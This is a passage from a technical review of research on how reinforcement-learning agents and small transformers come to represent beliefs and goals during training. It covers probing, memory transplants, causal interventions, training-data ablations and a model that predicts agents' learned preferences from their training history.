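| Mountain walk, starting orientation also hidden | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The correlations alone are weak evidence, because both quantities rise with training. The thresholds are more informative. In the deterministic mazes, no network with less than about 5 bits reached the maximum return.

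But most of those bits do not concern the treasure. The shorter maze has 102 non-terminal states, so an agent that visits them equally often and always represents its state exactly has log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits. Only one of these bits gives the treasure's direction, and the rest give the agent's position. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, so they must have represented both direction and position nearly completely. A network with 5 bits could in principle represent its position well and have lost the cue.

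Lambrechts and colleagues also added hidden variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. Information about the useful variables rose during training, while information about the useless ones fell. Both continued to change long after the agent had reached the optimal policy, just as the network in the gridworld kept changing internally after the agent's behaviour had settled.

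In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023) studied networks that predict reward but take no actions. They simulated an experiment in which mice smelled an odour and received a drink 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In a harder version, 10% of the drinks never came, so the odour did not reveal whether a drink was coming. The belief was a probability distribution over 25 hidden states, but the network was trained only to predict a single number, the expected future reward.

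For each version, the researchers trained 12 networks with 50 units. A linear readout of the untrained networks explained 38% of the variation in beliefs in the easier version and 41% in the harder one. After training, it explained 61% and 67%. The networks also got better at identifying the true state and approached the score of the ideal belief, which the researchers used as the ceiling.

Because networks scored highly even before training, a comparison with an untrained network is essential. A random recurrent network already retains traces of recent inputs, and a fitted readout can turn those traces into something like a belief. A test of how the memory changes over time distinguished trained from untrained networks more reliably. The ideal belief takes longer to return to its resting value after an odour than after a drink, and all the trained networks behaved this way, unlike the untrained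 ones.

Networks with only two units could also learn to predict the reward accurately, but their activations matched the beliefs less well. An agent can therefore solve a task without representing the full belief.

### Belief geometry in transformers

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict sequences of the letters A, B and C generated by Mess3, a program with three hidden states. A belief about which state the program is in can be represented as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. As an ideal observer reads more letters, its belief moves around the triangle, and the points it can reach form a fractal.

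The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's 64 final activations to the ideal beliefs, and the fractal appeared. It emerged gradually during training as the map's error fell. It also appeared when they fitted the map to 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the map sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal did not come from the fitting procedure.

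These controls don't show that the network represents more than its next prediction. According to *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), beliefs in Mess3 are linearly equivalent to next-letter probabilities, so no linear probe can separate the two. The mouse's sensor has the same problem.

Other processes do allow a test. Shai and colleagues describe one that emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit, then repeats. After either "01" or "10", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But the digit after that is always 0 if the sequence began with "01", and is 0 only a quarter of the time if it began with "10". A network that represents beliefs should distinguish these cases even though its prediction for the next digit is the same.

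*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* tested existing language models on 40 hidden processes. It compared how well probes recovered beliefs from the models' activations with how well the next-token probabilities alone could account for those beliefs. The extra belief information in the activations was larger for processes where theory predicted more, and was absent for Mess3, as predicted.

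An agent and its environment influence each other, whereas these processes ignore the model's output. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) comes closer to an agent's situation. It trains a transformer on the joint output of two processes that respond to each other. Beliefs about both processes became linearly readable within a few hundred training steps, with an R² of at least 0.992 by step 50,000. The transformer still only predicted the exchange and took no part in it.

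### When the probe's error rises again

In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) tested whether a network's representation steadily approaches the ideal belief during training, using 16 small transformers on Mess3. "Scale" here means the number of training steps, since all the transformers had the same size. Over 10 million steps, both the prediction error and the error of the belief probe fell smoothly, roughly following a power law. Farrugia-Roberts then trained one transformer for 100 million steps. The probe's error stopped falling, rose again, and seemed to be levelling off by the end.

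Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite network cannot represent the ideal belief exactly, so it settles on a nearby representation that it can produce. During training, its representation may come closer to the ideal than it is at the end. Suppose an activation starts at 1 and ends at 0.1, while the ideal value is 0.2. Its distance from the ideal starts at 0.8, falls to zero as it passes 0.2, and then rises to 0.1.

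This explanation predicted the levelling off before it appeared, but its simplest mathematical form does not fit the measurements closely, and the rise comes from a single run. Still, a rising probe error does not by itself show that a network is losing information, because the network may be moving towards a representation that differs slightly from the researcher's ideal.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

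In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained blind agents to reach a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents received only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading, so they could find a wall only by bumping into it.

The agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never encountered. Their path efficiency was 62.9%, where 100% means always succeeding by the shortest path. When the researchers limited the memory to the latest observation, success fell to almost zero. Performance improved as the memory covered more history, up to about 1,000 steps.

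To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues let an agent complete a journey, then gave its final memory to a second agent starting from the same place. The second agent took shortcuts and reached an efficiency of 85.0%. It did about as well on the journey in reverse, so the memory held more than a list of moves to repeat.

The proper comparison is a second agent with an empty memory, because the second agent had its own training on the task. The transplanted memory improved efficiency by 13 percentage points over an empty one, which is only part of the 22-point gain over the first agent. The researchers also moved an untrained network along the same path and transplanted its memory. This worked no better than an empty memory, so the benefit came from what the first agent had learned to store.

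A separate network could draw a rough floor plan from the memory. Its plans overlapped with the real ones by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when it drew them from the memory of an untrained network. The memory retained less about detours than about the rest of the route.

The researchers found no convincing evidence of such maps in agents with a depth camera. They suggest that agents build maps only when the task has no easier solution. Finding a map in a blind agent is therefore weak evidence that a sighted agent has one.

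In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2026), Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan describe an agent that searches for food and water in a 96-by-96 world while seeing only its surroundings. Agents without memory could not survive for long. The researchers could use the full agent's memory to predict its position 50 to 100 steps ahead, and they interpret this as implicit planning. But they had also trained the agent to keep track of its position, so some of this spatial information did not emerge from the search for food alone. An agent's future position would also be predictable if it walked steadily towards a remembered food patch without comparing possible routes.

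### Using position as memory

An agent can also store information outside its network. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, built a maze with a wide corridor that ends in a left and a right branch. A patch of grass at the start means the reward is on the left, and sand means it is on the right. The agent sees only one tile in each direction, so the patch soon disappears from view.

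They compared an agent with recurrent memory to one without memory. Both found the reward at least 97% of the time. The agent without memory could do this by moving to the correct side as soon as it saw the patch. From then on, the nearest wall indicated which way to turn.

To reveal the difference, the researchers pushed each agent to the opposite side of the corridor after three steps.

| Probability of reaching the reward | With memory | Without memory |
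|---|---|---|
| Grass, no push | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Sand, no push | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| Grass, pushed to the right | 99.6% | 10.7% |
| Sand, pushed to the left | 99.6% | 0.4% |

The agent with memory crossed back and found the reward, while the other agent usually followed the wrong wall. A designer who watched only the undisturbed runs could have concluded that both agents remembered the patch.

The push tests only one place where the agent might have stored the information. In a richer environment, an agent could also store it by leaving a door open or moving an object, and each would need its own test.

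### A wrong belief can look like a wrong goal

Suppose a mouse goes to the left door when the cheese is behind the right one. Even many such choices may not show whether the mouse wants to go left or wants the cheese and believes it is behind the left door.

Let p be the odds the mouse gives to "left" before any signal. Let L be the factor by which the signals change those odds, and let v be how much the mouse values cheese behind the left door relative to cheese behind the right. Opening the left door is better if

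p × L × v > 1

Doubling p has the same effect as doubling v, so a researcher who varies the signals can learn the product pv, but not whether the mouse expects cheese on the left or prefers it there.

Researchers can control for missing information by making the hidden state visible. If the mouse can see cheese behind the right door only and still goes left, missing information no longer explains its choice. If it goes right, the researcher can show it cheese behind both doors. A mouse that prefers the left door should still go left, while one that had only expected cheese there has no reason to favour either door. Habit could also decide between equally good doors, so this test works better with a small extra reward on the right.

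Shah and colleagues' agent could observe its negative rewards, so here too, missing information alone does not explain why it kept following the wrong bot between spheres.

An agent may also have the right belief and the right goal but fail to act on them. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that moved through a grid containing walls, a key and a locked door. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction. The researchers asked for the reports separately from the decisions, so the reports do not prove that the model was using this knowledge when it chose. They do make ignorance of the wall a less obvious explanation for those choices.

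### A memory can hold history that the agent never uses

A probe could compute the belief from the memory of a mouse that stored every sensor signal, even if the mouse chose doors at random. A successful probe therefore does not show that the agent has computed the belief or uses it.

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) use a stricter test in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation Under Partial Observability*. They train one network to translate the agent's memory into the ideal belief and another to translate the belief back. They also check whether the translated states lead to equally good actions.

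The two-door example shows why the reverse translation matters. The sequences "left" and "left, right, left" both give a belief of 0.85. A memory that contains only the belief is the same in both cases, but a record of the signals differs, so it can't be reconstructed from the belief.

One of their tasks resembles the two-door example. A tiger is behind one door and a treasure is behind the other. Opening the wrong door loses 100 points, finding the treasure gains 10, and listening for the tiger loses 1 and gives an unreliable signal. If the agent is 85% sure which door hides the treasure, opening that door would lose 6.5 points on average. At 97% it would gain 6.7, so a good agent has to keep track of how sure it is.

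Ordinary recurrent agents came close to the best possible return in most of the tasks, but translating the belief into their memory produced large errors. Translating in the other direction, from memory to belief, was easy even for an untrained recurrent layer, which confirms that success in that direction alone is weak evidence of learning. When Kuo and colleagues also trained agents to predict their next observations and rewards, a compact layer of the network came much closer to the ideal belief.

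A failed reverse translation shows only that the memory contains more than the belief. The agent may still use the belief and ignore the rest. Testing this requires intervening on the memory, as Wijmans and colleagues did with their transplants.

Such an intervention does not always have the expected effect. The blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes two agents that had to avoid colliding in three narrow corridors. A probe of one agent's memory could barely predict the other agent's hidden goal at the start, with an F1 score of 0.34, but reached 0.90 by the fifth step. Adding the probe's directions to the memory hardly changed what the agent did, and only one of the three had more effect than a random direction. By the fifth step, the other agent's movements partly reveal its goal, so the probe may have been detecting that agent's position.

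Okcu and colleagues found a similar gap. They could predict how settled the model's choice was from activations late in its reasoning. But adding a direction associated with an action produced that action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing all the activations at the last 12 tokens worked in up to 20.8% of cases. Like other null results, the failure of the added direction does not show that the model ignores the information.

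### Each checkpoint visits different states

An agent's policy determines which situations it gets into. An early checkpoint may wander near the start of a maze, while a later one travels its whole length. If researchers measure each checkpoint on its own episodes, they change the network and the test data at the same time.

This can produce an apparent gain in knowledge. Suppose an early agent in the T-maze visits only eight states, equally often. Even if it always knows its exact state, the mutual information between its memory and its state cannot exceed log₂ 8 = 3 bits. When it learns to visit all 102 states, the limit rises to 6.67 bits. The estimate could more than double even if the agent always knew its exact state at both checkpoints.

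Lambrechts and colleagues obtained their main results on episodes generated by the current policy, so those results have this problem. As a control, they also tested the networks on histories from other policies, including a fully random one. A random policy generates the same kind of histories at every checkpoint, but mutual information still rose during training. The networks had therefore become better at processing histories, not just at reaching more informative places. Mutual information was lower when actions were more random, so what the networks had learned worked best on familiar histories.

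Studies of sequence prediction avoid the problem more easily. Farrugia-Roberts, for example, tested every checkpoint on the same 1,024 sequences. For an agent, it makes sense to report results on both a fixed set of histories and the agent's own. The fixed set isolates changes in the network, but it may contain situations the agent would never reach.

### Regret when information is missing

If a mouse gets one sensor signal and a reward of 1 for choosing the right door, its best policy is to follow the signal, for an average return of 0.85. Someone who knew where the cheese was would get 1, so even a mouse that follows the best policy has a regret of 0.15 relative to that person.

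To separate missing information from poor decisions, let V_full be the best expected return when the state is visible, V_obs the best return possible with the agent's own observations, and V_π the return of its policy. Then

V_full − V_π = (V_full − V_obs) + (V_obs − V_π)

The left side is the regret with full information. Only V_obs − V_π measures how much better the agent could have done with the information it had. A mouse that always goes left gets 0.5, so its regret is also 0.5, of which 0.15 comes from missing information and 0.35 from ignoring the sensor.

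For a fixed environment, V_full − V_obs is the same for every policy. Measuring regret against V_full instead of V_obs therefore raises the whole regret curve by a constant, without moving its sudden drops. But it distorts comparisons between environments, and it can make an agent that has learned all it can look as if it still has much to learn.

Wijmans and colleagues measured the blind agents' efficiency, 62.9%, against the shortest path on the map, which no blind agent in an unknown house could reliably find. The researchers also tested a simple wall-following rule, supplying the direction to turn at each wall. It achieved only 46%, so the learned agents did well for the information they had.

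The proper control is the best policy that has the same observations as the agent. Kuo and colleagues could use this control because they chose tasks small enough to compute that policy. In most environments it can't be computed, so researchers have to rely on rougher comparisons.

Okcu and colleagues apply a similar split to single decisions. They estimate the model's belief with probes and infer from its choices how much it values each state. They divide the expected regret of an action into the value of knowing the true state and the "belief-action gap", which is the loss compared with the best action under the estimated belief. If the mouse's belief in "left" is 0.85 and it opens the right door, its expected regret is 0.85, of which 0.15 is the value of knowing the state and 0.70 is the gap.

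Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap fell from 0.467 before the model reasoned to 0.268 afterwards, while the value of knowing the state rose from 0.214 to 0.314. This rise may mostly reflect a worse probe rather than less certainty in the model, because the prompt showed the model the entire grid, and the probe's accuracy at reading the location on states it had not been trained on fell from 34.8% to 13.1%. The inferred values are also rough, since even after reasoning they predicted only 45.2% of new choices among four actions.

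### What passive data cannot settle

Researchers cannot answer some questions about an agent by watching it, however long they watch. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) distinguishes three levels of causal question, associated with seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing concerns which things occur together, doing concerns what would happen if someone changed one of them, and imagining concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

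Déletang and colleagues illustrate the difference between seeing and doing with two agents in a T-shaped maze. In the levels where they watched the agents, a reward pill was always on the left when the floor was sand and on the right when it was grass. Both agents collected the pill at least 98% of the time.

To find out whether the pill's position guides an agent, one needs the probability that it goes left if someone places the pill on the left regardless of the floor:

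P(goes left | do(pill left)) = Σ_f P(goes left | floor f, pill left) P(floor f)

Here "do" marks a deliberate change. The sum includes the case of a grass floor with the pill on the left, which never occurs in the passive data. Two agents can therefore behave identically in every recorded episode but differ in this case.

When the researchers moved the pill independently of the floor, one agent still found it 99.6% of the time. The other went to the pill's side in only about half of the runs, because it was mostly following the floor.

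In another example, two agents, one red and one blue, step left or right at the same moment. One chooses at random and the other copies it, with occasional errors. Watching them leaves the probability that the blue agent leads at exactly 0.5. If the researcher forces the red agent to go left, that probability rises to 0.82 when the blue agent goes right and falls to 0.36 when it also goes left.

Working out what would have happened in a particular past case requires further assumptions if nobody can rerun it. Déletang and colleagues consider an agent that took a red pill when one of two gates was open, and ask which pill it would have taken if the other gate had been open. Their model gives red a probability of 0.992, but only because they assume that every agent prefers either red or green and use data from agents of both kinds. With a simulator, researchers can go back to the start, open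 the other gate and observe which pill the agent takes.

Passive data can answer a causal question when they contain the right variation and no hidden factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. If floor and pill had varied independently, observation alone would have identified the agent that followed the floor. That agent had trained only on the two matching combinations of floor and pill, while the agent that found the pill had trained on all four.

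## Changing the training experience to find what it causes

This difference in training probably explains why one agent followed the floor and the other followed the pill, but comparing two trained agents cannot rule out other causes. The direct test is to train many agents that differ only in that part of their training and compare the results.

Editing a finished network shows only which components it needs now, so it can't replace this test. The network may have needed other components earlier to learn, and with different training it might have learned to do without one it now relies on.

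### Holding activations fixed throughout training

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* applied this idea to small two-layer transformers. Each transformer was given two images, each followed by a label, and then had to label a repeat of one of them. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model had to use the labels given earlier in the sequence to answer reliably. Accuracy stayed at about 50% while the model guessed between the two labels, then jumped to nearly 100% as induction heads formed.

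In the finished model, removing the strongest of the eight second-layer heads reduced accuracy by 1%, and removing any other had almost no effect. The researchers then retrained the model with only one of these heads active from the start. Each head could learn the task alone, but did so later than the full network. The additional heads had therefore made learning faster, an effect that tests of the finished model could not reveal.

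The researchers also used a method they call clamping. They set chosen activations to ideal values from the first training step onwards and let the rest of the network learn as usual. A simple case shows what this can uncover. Suppose a task requires three numbers a, b and c to have a product of 1, and each starts at 0.1. Gradient descent on the loss ½(1 − abc)² changes a at the rate

(1 − abc) × bc

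which is about 0.01 at the start, so the loss begins with a plateau. If b and c are clamped at 1, the rate is 0.9 at the start and shrinks smoothly as a approaches 1. The plateau came from the three numbers depending on each other.

Clamping split the induction head's work into three parts that behave similarly. The first layer passes information about each item to the next position. The second layer matches the repeated image to its earlier appearance and copies the label to the output. With an ideal first layer, the jump took about 75,000 iterations instead of 200,000. With ideal matching, the model learned to copy smoothly, with no jump. Earlier work had mostly treated copying as easy and concentrated on matching.

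The researchers got a different result when they supplied ideal matching to checkpoints from an ordinary run. Copying still seemed to appear suddenly, because it had developed alongside imperfect matching, and correcting the matching afterwards doesn't change how copying developed.

In an ordinary run, using more kinds of image or more labels made the jump come later. Clamping also showed that more kinds of image slowed matching but not copying, while more labels did the reverse.

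But a clamp can change more than the researcher intends. Fixing the attention of one first-layer head made little difference, but fixing all eight slowed learning severely, perhaps because some normally help with copying. The ideal first layer also made the task a little easier, because it kept separate pieces of information that the network normally has to disentangle.

### Removing levels from the gridworld

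In the cheese gridworld, Elliott and colleagues changed the training levels instead. Near misses, in which the mouse just misses cheese next to the top left corner, had stood out in the susceptibilities during the blind phase. The researchers trained 100 agents without these near misses to see whether fewer would reach the cheese phase.

The change removed about 20 of the 14,520 possible starting positions, which would have made up roughly one in 1,200 training episodes. As a control, the researchers trained another 100 agents without the mirror-image levels at the bottom right corner.

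| Levels removed | Runs | In cheese phase by checkpoint 5,000 | In cheese phase by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 35% | 91% (96 runs) |
| Mirror-image levels | 100 | 37% | 89% (89 runs) |
| Near misses | 100 | 18% | 67% (67 runs) |

Chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between 67 and 89 runs, so the experiment is good evidence that starting in these levels helps the agent move on to seeking cheese. The levels aren't essential, since two thirds of the agents moved on to seeking cheese without them, and some of the others might have done so with more training.

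The experiment provides less evidence about susceptibilities. A person who watched the blind mouse stop one step from the cheese could have picked the same levels. The control levels had the cheese in the opposite corner, where the blind mouse never ends up, so they differed from the removed levels in more than their susceptibilities. A harder test would remove levels with low susceptibilities but the cheese still near the top left corner.

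Removing a starting position also doesn't stop the agent from reaching that position later in an episode. If the cheese is just to the right of the corner, a mouse that starts in the middle of the grid can still wander into the left column and arrive at one of the "removed" positions. The agents therefore still had some experience of these positions, though less than they would have had otherwise.

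The researchers also tested whether the training levels can determine which direction the network treats as special. When the cheese is always placed at random, the special direction varies between runs, and the direction with the mouse to the right of the cheese is the only special one in around 15% of them. Replacing 20% of the training levels with ones where the mouse starts directly to the right of the cheese raised that share to 60 of 100 runs, and replacing 30% raised it to 77. They measured all the susceptibilities on uniformly random levels, so the pattern can't come from measuring on the altered mixture.

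Comparing agents that skipped the corner phase with agents that went through it gives weaker evidence, because the researchers did not choose which agents skipped it, and most of the apparent trace of the phase came from differences in timing.

A controlled version would make many copies of one checkpoint from the blind phase, then choose training levels so that some copies go through the corner phase and others skip it. After reaching the cheese phase, all the copies would train on the same levels for the same time.

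Elliott and colleagues also used susceptibilities to calculate which change in the levels should most affect the separation between the two clusters in the cheese phase, then trained agents on the altered levels. The results were not clear enough to pursue. Hitchcock and colleagues correctly predicted that sparse grids would speed up learning, so the approach can work, but it is not yet a dependable way to design training data.

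### The same example can help and later hurt

The near misses stood out in the blind phase, but the researchers removed them for the whole run, so the experiment doesn't show when they matter. Lee and colleagues address this question with what they call stagewise data attribution.

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributes to what a model learns. It usually gives one score for the whole of training. Lee and colleagues instead calculate a score at each checkpoint, using many slightly perturbed copies of the network:

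influence of example i on example j = −Cov(loss on i, loss on j)

If the influence is negative, giving more weight to i should reduce the loss on j. Susceptibilities use the same kind of covariance.

Singular learning theory predicts that influence will change during training. Suppose the posterior is divided between an old solution with probability p and a new one with probability 1 − p. The covariance then includes the extra term

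p(1 − p) × dᵢ × dⱼ

where dᵢ is the difference between the two solutions in their average loss on i. If both examples have a difference of 0.4, this term is 0.04 when the solutions are equally likely, but only 0.0016 when one has a probability of 99%. Influence can therefore peak at a transition, especially between the examples on which the solutions differ most. If the new solution is better on one example and worse on the other, the term has the opposite sign, so the influence can also flip.

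Lee and colleagues tested this on a small linear network that learned the features of eight living things. It first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and then dogs from cats. Early on, training on the dog helped the network learn about the sparrow, because both are animals, but it hurt that learning once the network had to separate mammals from birds.

The researchers then removed the dog for just 100 epochs (passes through the data) at different points. Removing it at around epoch 3,000 harmed learning about the cat the most, and removing it at around epoch 6,000 helped the most. A single score for the whole run would add these effects together and could hide both.

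A similar experiment used a language model with 3 million parameters. For 500 steps at a time, it gave four times the usual weight to tokens that continue a repeated pattern, which induction heads help predict. Without this change, induction heads formed at about step 7,000. Extra weight in the earliest windows delayed them or prevented stable ones from forming. Extra weight from step 2,000 to 2,500 barely changed when they formed, and in windows starting at steps 4,000 and 5,000 it made them form earlier, as early as step 5,000.

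This roughly matched the influence scores from the unaltered run, where influence among these tokens fell slowly for 2,000 steps and then quickly. All the runs used the same initial parameters and data order, so the extra weight and its timing caused the differences between them. But because they all had the same starting point, the experiment can't show how much the useful window would shift in a run with a different one.

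The same method would suit the gridworld. Some runs could remove the near misses only in the blind phase, when they stand out in the susceptibilities, and others only in the corner phase, when the agent is about to change its policy. Comparing these runs would show when the near misses matter.

### What these experiments cost

Training runs for the image-and-label task took about seven minutes on a laptop. A gridworld run took about four hours on one graphics processor, so the 305 runs in the removal experiment needed roughly 1,200 hours of processor time. Nobody could retrain a frontier language model that many times. Researchers can save computation by copying a checkpoint and changing only the training that follows, but this can't test the effect of anything the model learned before the copy.

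Small experiments need many runs because chance affects how each one develops. If the gridworld experiment had used ten agents per group instead of 100, then at the same success rates about seven agents would have succeeded in one group and nine in the other, which would be weak evidence of an effect.

Removing data also has side effects. The remaining examples make up a larger share of the data, so a control group should lose a similar number of comparable examples. If the removal delays learning, agents compared at the same training step will be at different stages of development. In reinforcement learning, an agent whose policy has changed also visits different states and so generates different training data. An effect that appears late in training may come from this new data and not directly from the missing examples.

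Given these costs, it would be useful to predict what a training run will produce before paying for it.

### Agents trained on one goal after another

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to do this for agents that search for objects in 8-by-8 mazes. Each object has a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. The agent sees an image of the whole maze, gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object, and loses 0.1 for each step that doesn't reach it. An episode ends after 200 steps if the agent hasn't reached the goal.

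Each of the 12 possible goals was a black, red or blue cross, plus, diamond or ring. The researchers trained one agent on each goal. They then made copies of each agent and trained every copy on a second goal, one of the eight red or black objects. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two, or 108 in total. For a later analysis, they trained 190 more with a second object in the maze that gave no reward, bringing the total to 298.

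The researchers measured the agents' learned preferences by putting them in mazes with two objects and recording which one they reached first. They added a new colour and two new shapes, for a total of 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran each agent 100 times on every pair.

The agents had no training on most of these choices, so their preferences could have been incoherent. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference:

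P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 1 more than B, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time. If B also scores 1 more than C, it should choose A over C 88% of the time. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would not fit any set of scores.

The researchers fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs. Among the remaining pairs in which the agent had a clear preference, the scores predicted the preferred object 89.7% of the time. One number per object can therefore summarise most of an agent's choices. This doesn't establish that the agent represents goals internally, since a simple tendency to move towards certain shapes could produce equally consistent choices. But the agents saw the whole maze, so a preference can't just reflect which object they found first.

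Averaging the scores over all objects with a given colour or shape revealed several patterns:

- Shape usually mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the walls were also black.
- Early goals persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still had a strong preference for blue objects and for diamonds.
- A shared feature crowded out new ones. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.
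- Order mattered when two goals had a feature in common. Reversing the two stages could then change the final preferences considerably. When the goals had nothing in common, the researchers saw no strong effect of order.

The third pattern resembles blocking in animal learning. An animal that associates a light with food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food.

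### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young reproduce these patterns with a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, and simulates how training would change them.

The value v of an object is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. The feature values are u = Sw, where S is a matrix the researchers fit to the data. Let φ be a list with a 1 for each feature the goal has and a 0 for the others, so that v = φ·u. If the goal is the only object in the maze, the predicted probability of reaching it is

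P = e^v / (1 + e^v)

Simulated training increases the objective

J = P + τh(P)

where h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P) is the entropy, which is highest when P is one half. The constant τ keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfect. By the chain rule, the gradient has three factors:

- dJ/dP = 1 + τ log((1 − P)/P) = 1 − τv
- dP/dv = P(1 − P)
- dv/dw = Sᵀφ

Multiplying them gives

∇J = (1 − τv) P(1 − P) Sᵀφ

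Every step therefore moves w in the same direction, Sᵀφ, and training stops when v reaches 1/τ. This makes it possible to skip to the end of a stage. If K = SSᵀ, the feature values after training are

new u = u + [(1/τ − v) / (φ·Kφ)] × Kφ

The matrix K describes how training on one feature affects the value of another. These are the fitted entries for three of the features:

| | Red | Cross | Diamond |
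|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.516 | −0.414 | 0.352 |
| Cross | −0.414 | 8.882 | −0.792 |
| Diamond | 0.352 | −0.792 | 3.500 |

The fitted τ is 0.698, so training stops at a value of 1.43. Suppose all feature values start at zero (in the fitted model they start slightly lower) and the first goal is a red diamond. Adding the red and diamond columns of K gives Kφ, which is 4.868 for red, 3.852 for diamond and −1.206 for cross. The red and diamond entries add up to φ·Kφ, which is 8.720. Multiplying Kφ by 1.43/8.720 gives values of 0.80 for red, 0.63 for diamond and −0.20 for cross.

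Now the goal changes to a red cross. Its value is already 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, so training only has to add 0.83. Kφ is 4.102 for red, 8.468 for cross and −0.440 for diamond, and φ·Kφ is 12.570. The update adds 0.27 to red and 0.56 to cross, and subtracts 0.03 from diamond. The table compares the results with those from other training histories, calculated in the same way.

| Training history | Red | Cross | Diamond |
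|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

When the agent trains on the red diamond first, it already values red when the second stage begins, so that stage ends before crosses gain much value. Diamonds keep almost all their value because nothing in the second stage penalises them. Given a blue diamond and a blue cross, this agent should choose the diamond in 56% of the cases where it reaches either one, even though its last goal was a cross. An agent trained with the stages reversed should prefer the cross.

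### How well the predictions hold up

The method has 57 fitted constants, the same for all 298 agents. To test it, Brown and Young compared its predictions with the agents' choices. They measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for perfect predictions. They also tested a version that ignores the order of the stages and one that uses only the last stage.

| Method | Training histories left out at random | Fitted to one stage, tested on two | Fitted without the extra object, tested with it |
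|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignoring order | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Last stage only | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Guessing | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

The two right-hand columns are the most impressive because they show results for kinds of training the method had not been fitted to. When fitted only to agents with one goal, it predicted the choices of agents with two goals with about half the error of guessing.

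The version that uses only the last stage fails, which is strong evidence that earlier training still affects the agents' choices. The evidence that this method captures the effects of order is weaker, because ignoring order makes the predictions only slightly worse. Brown and Young accept that their model may not yet describe these effects fully.

The assumption that colour and shape values add up also limits accuracy. The error was still 0.125 when the researchers fitted feature values directly to each agent's choices, but fell to 0.092 when they fitted a separate value to every object. Some agents may therefore value particular combinations, such as red crosses, in a way that no sum of feature values can express.

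Each training history also had only one agent. In the gridworld, agents with identical training could differ internally, and maze agents with identical training may likewise differ in their preferences. The researchers argue that having so many related histories partly makes up for this. The many histories help show average patterns, but repeated runs would show how much of the remaining error is due to chance and how typical one agent's preferences are of its training history. The results also come from one kind of network, one training algorithm and one game.

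The ten numbers are fitted to behaviour, so they may not correspond to anything inside the network. Activation steering could test whether they do. If the method predicts that one agent values crosses twice as much as another, suppressing whatever represents crosses in both agents should change the first agent's choices more.

### Four assumptions about larger models

The maze study is the first worked example of a broader research agenda, developmental cognitive interpretability. Its aim is to describe an AI system in terms of goals, beliefs and motivations, to model how these change during training, and so to predict behaviour in situations that would be too dangerous to test. This differs from most developmental interpretability, which starts from the network's internal structure. The agenda makes four assumptions:

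1. A system's behaviour in unfamiliar situations has some structure and is not arbitrary.
2. A small set of interpretable variables can capture that structure.
3. Information about training is enough to predict how those variables change, without examining the trained system.
4. Relationships learned from similar systems carry over to new kinds of training and new situations.

In the mazes, the consistent preferences support the first assumption and the success of one score per object supports the second. The predictions for agents left out of the fitting support the third, and the tests on new kinds of training support the fourth.

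For language models, the first two have some support. Score models like the one used in the mazes also describe many of the choices language models make, and researchers have found simple internal representations of the personas language models adopt. But small details of the context can greatly change how a language model behaves, which would make any short list of preferences incomplete.

No one has directly demonstrated the third and fourth assumptions in language models. The best indirect evidence is that researchers can use a model's size and amount of training data to forecast its average error at predicting text. But a regular trend in average error doesn't imply that motivations change as regularly.

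Two conditions of the maze study will be hard to reproduce with language models. Brown and Young designed the objects, so they knew in advance which features could matter, but nobody has a complete list of what a language model might come to value. They could also fit their method to hundreds of trained agents. For a frontier model, the constants would have to come from smaller or older models, so the approach depends on the fourth assumption. A first test would be to train small language models on different sequences of character traits and predict each model's choices from its training sequence alone before measuring those choices.

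## What agents learn about a teacher that chooses their training levels

Brown and Young fixed each agent's sequence of goals before training began. In unsupervised environment design (UED), a program called the teacher picks the levels during training, usually favouring those from which the agent still has most to learn. The agent's results affect which levels come next, so an agent could in principle learn how its teacher chooses.

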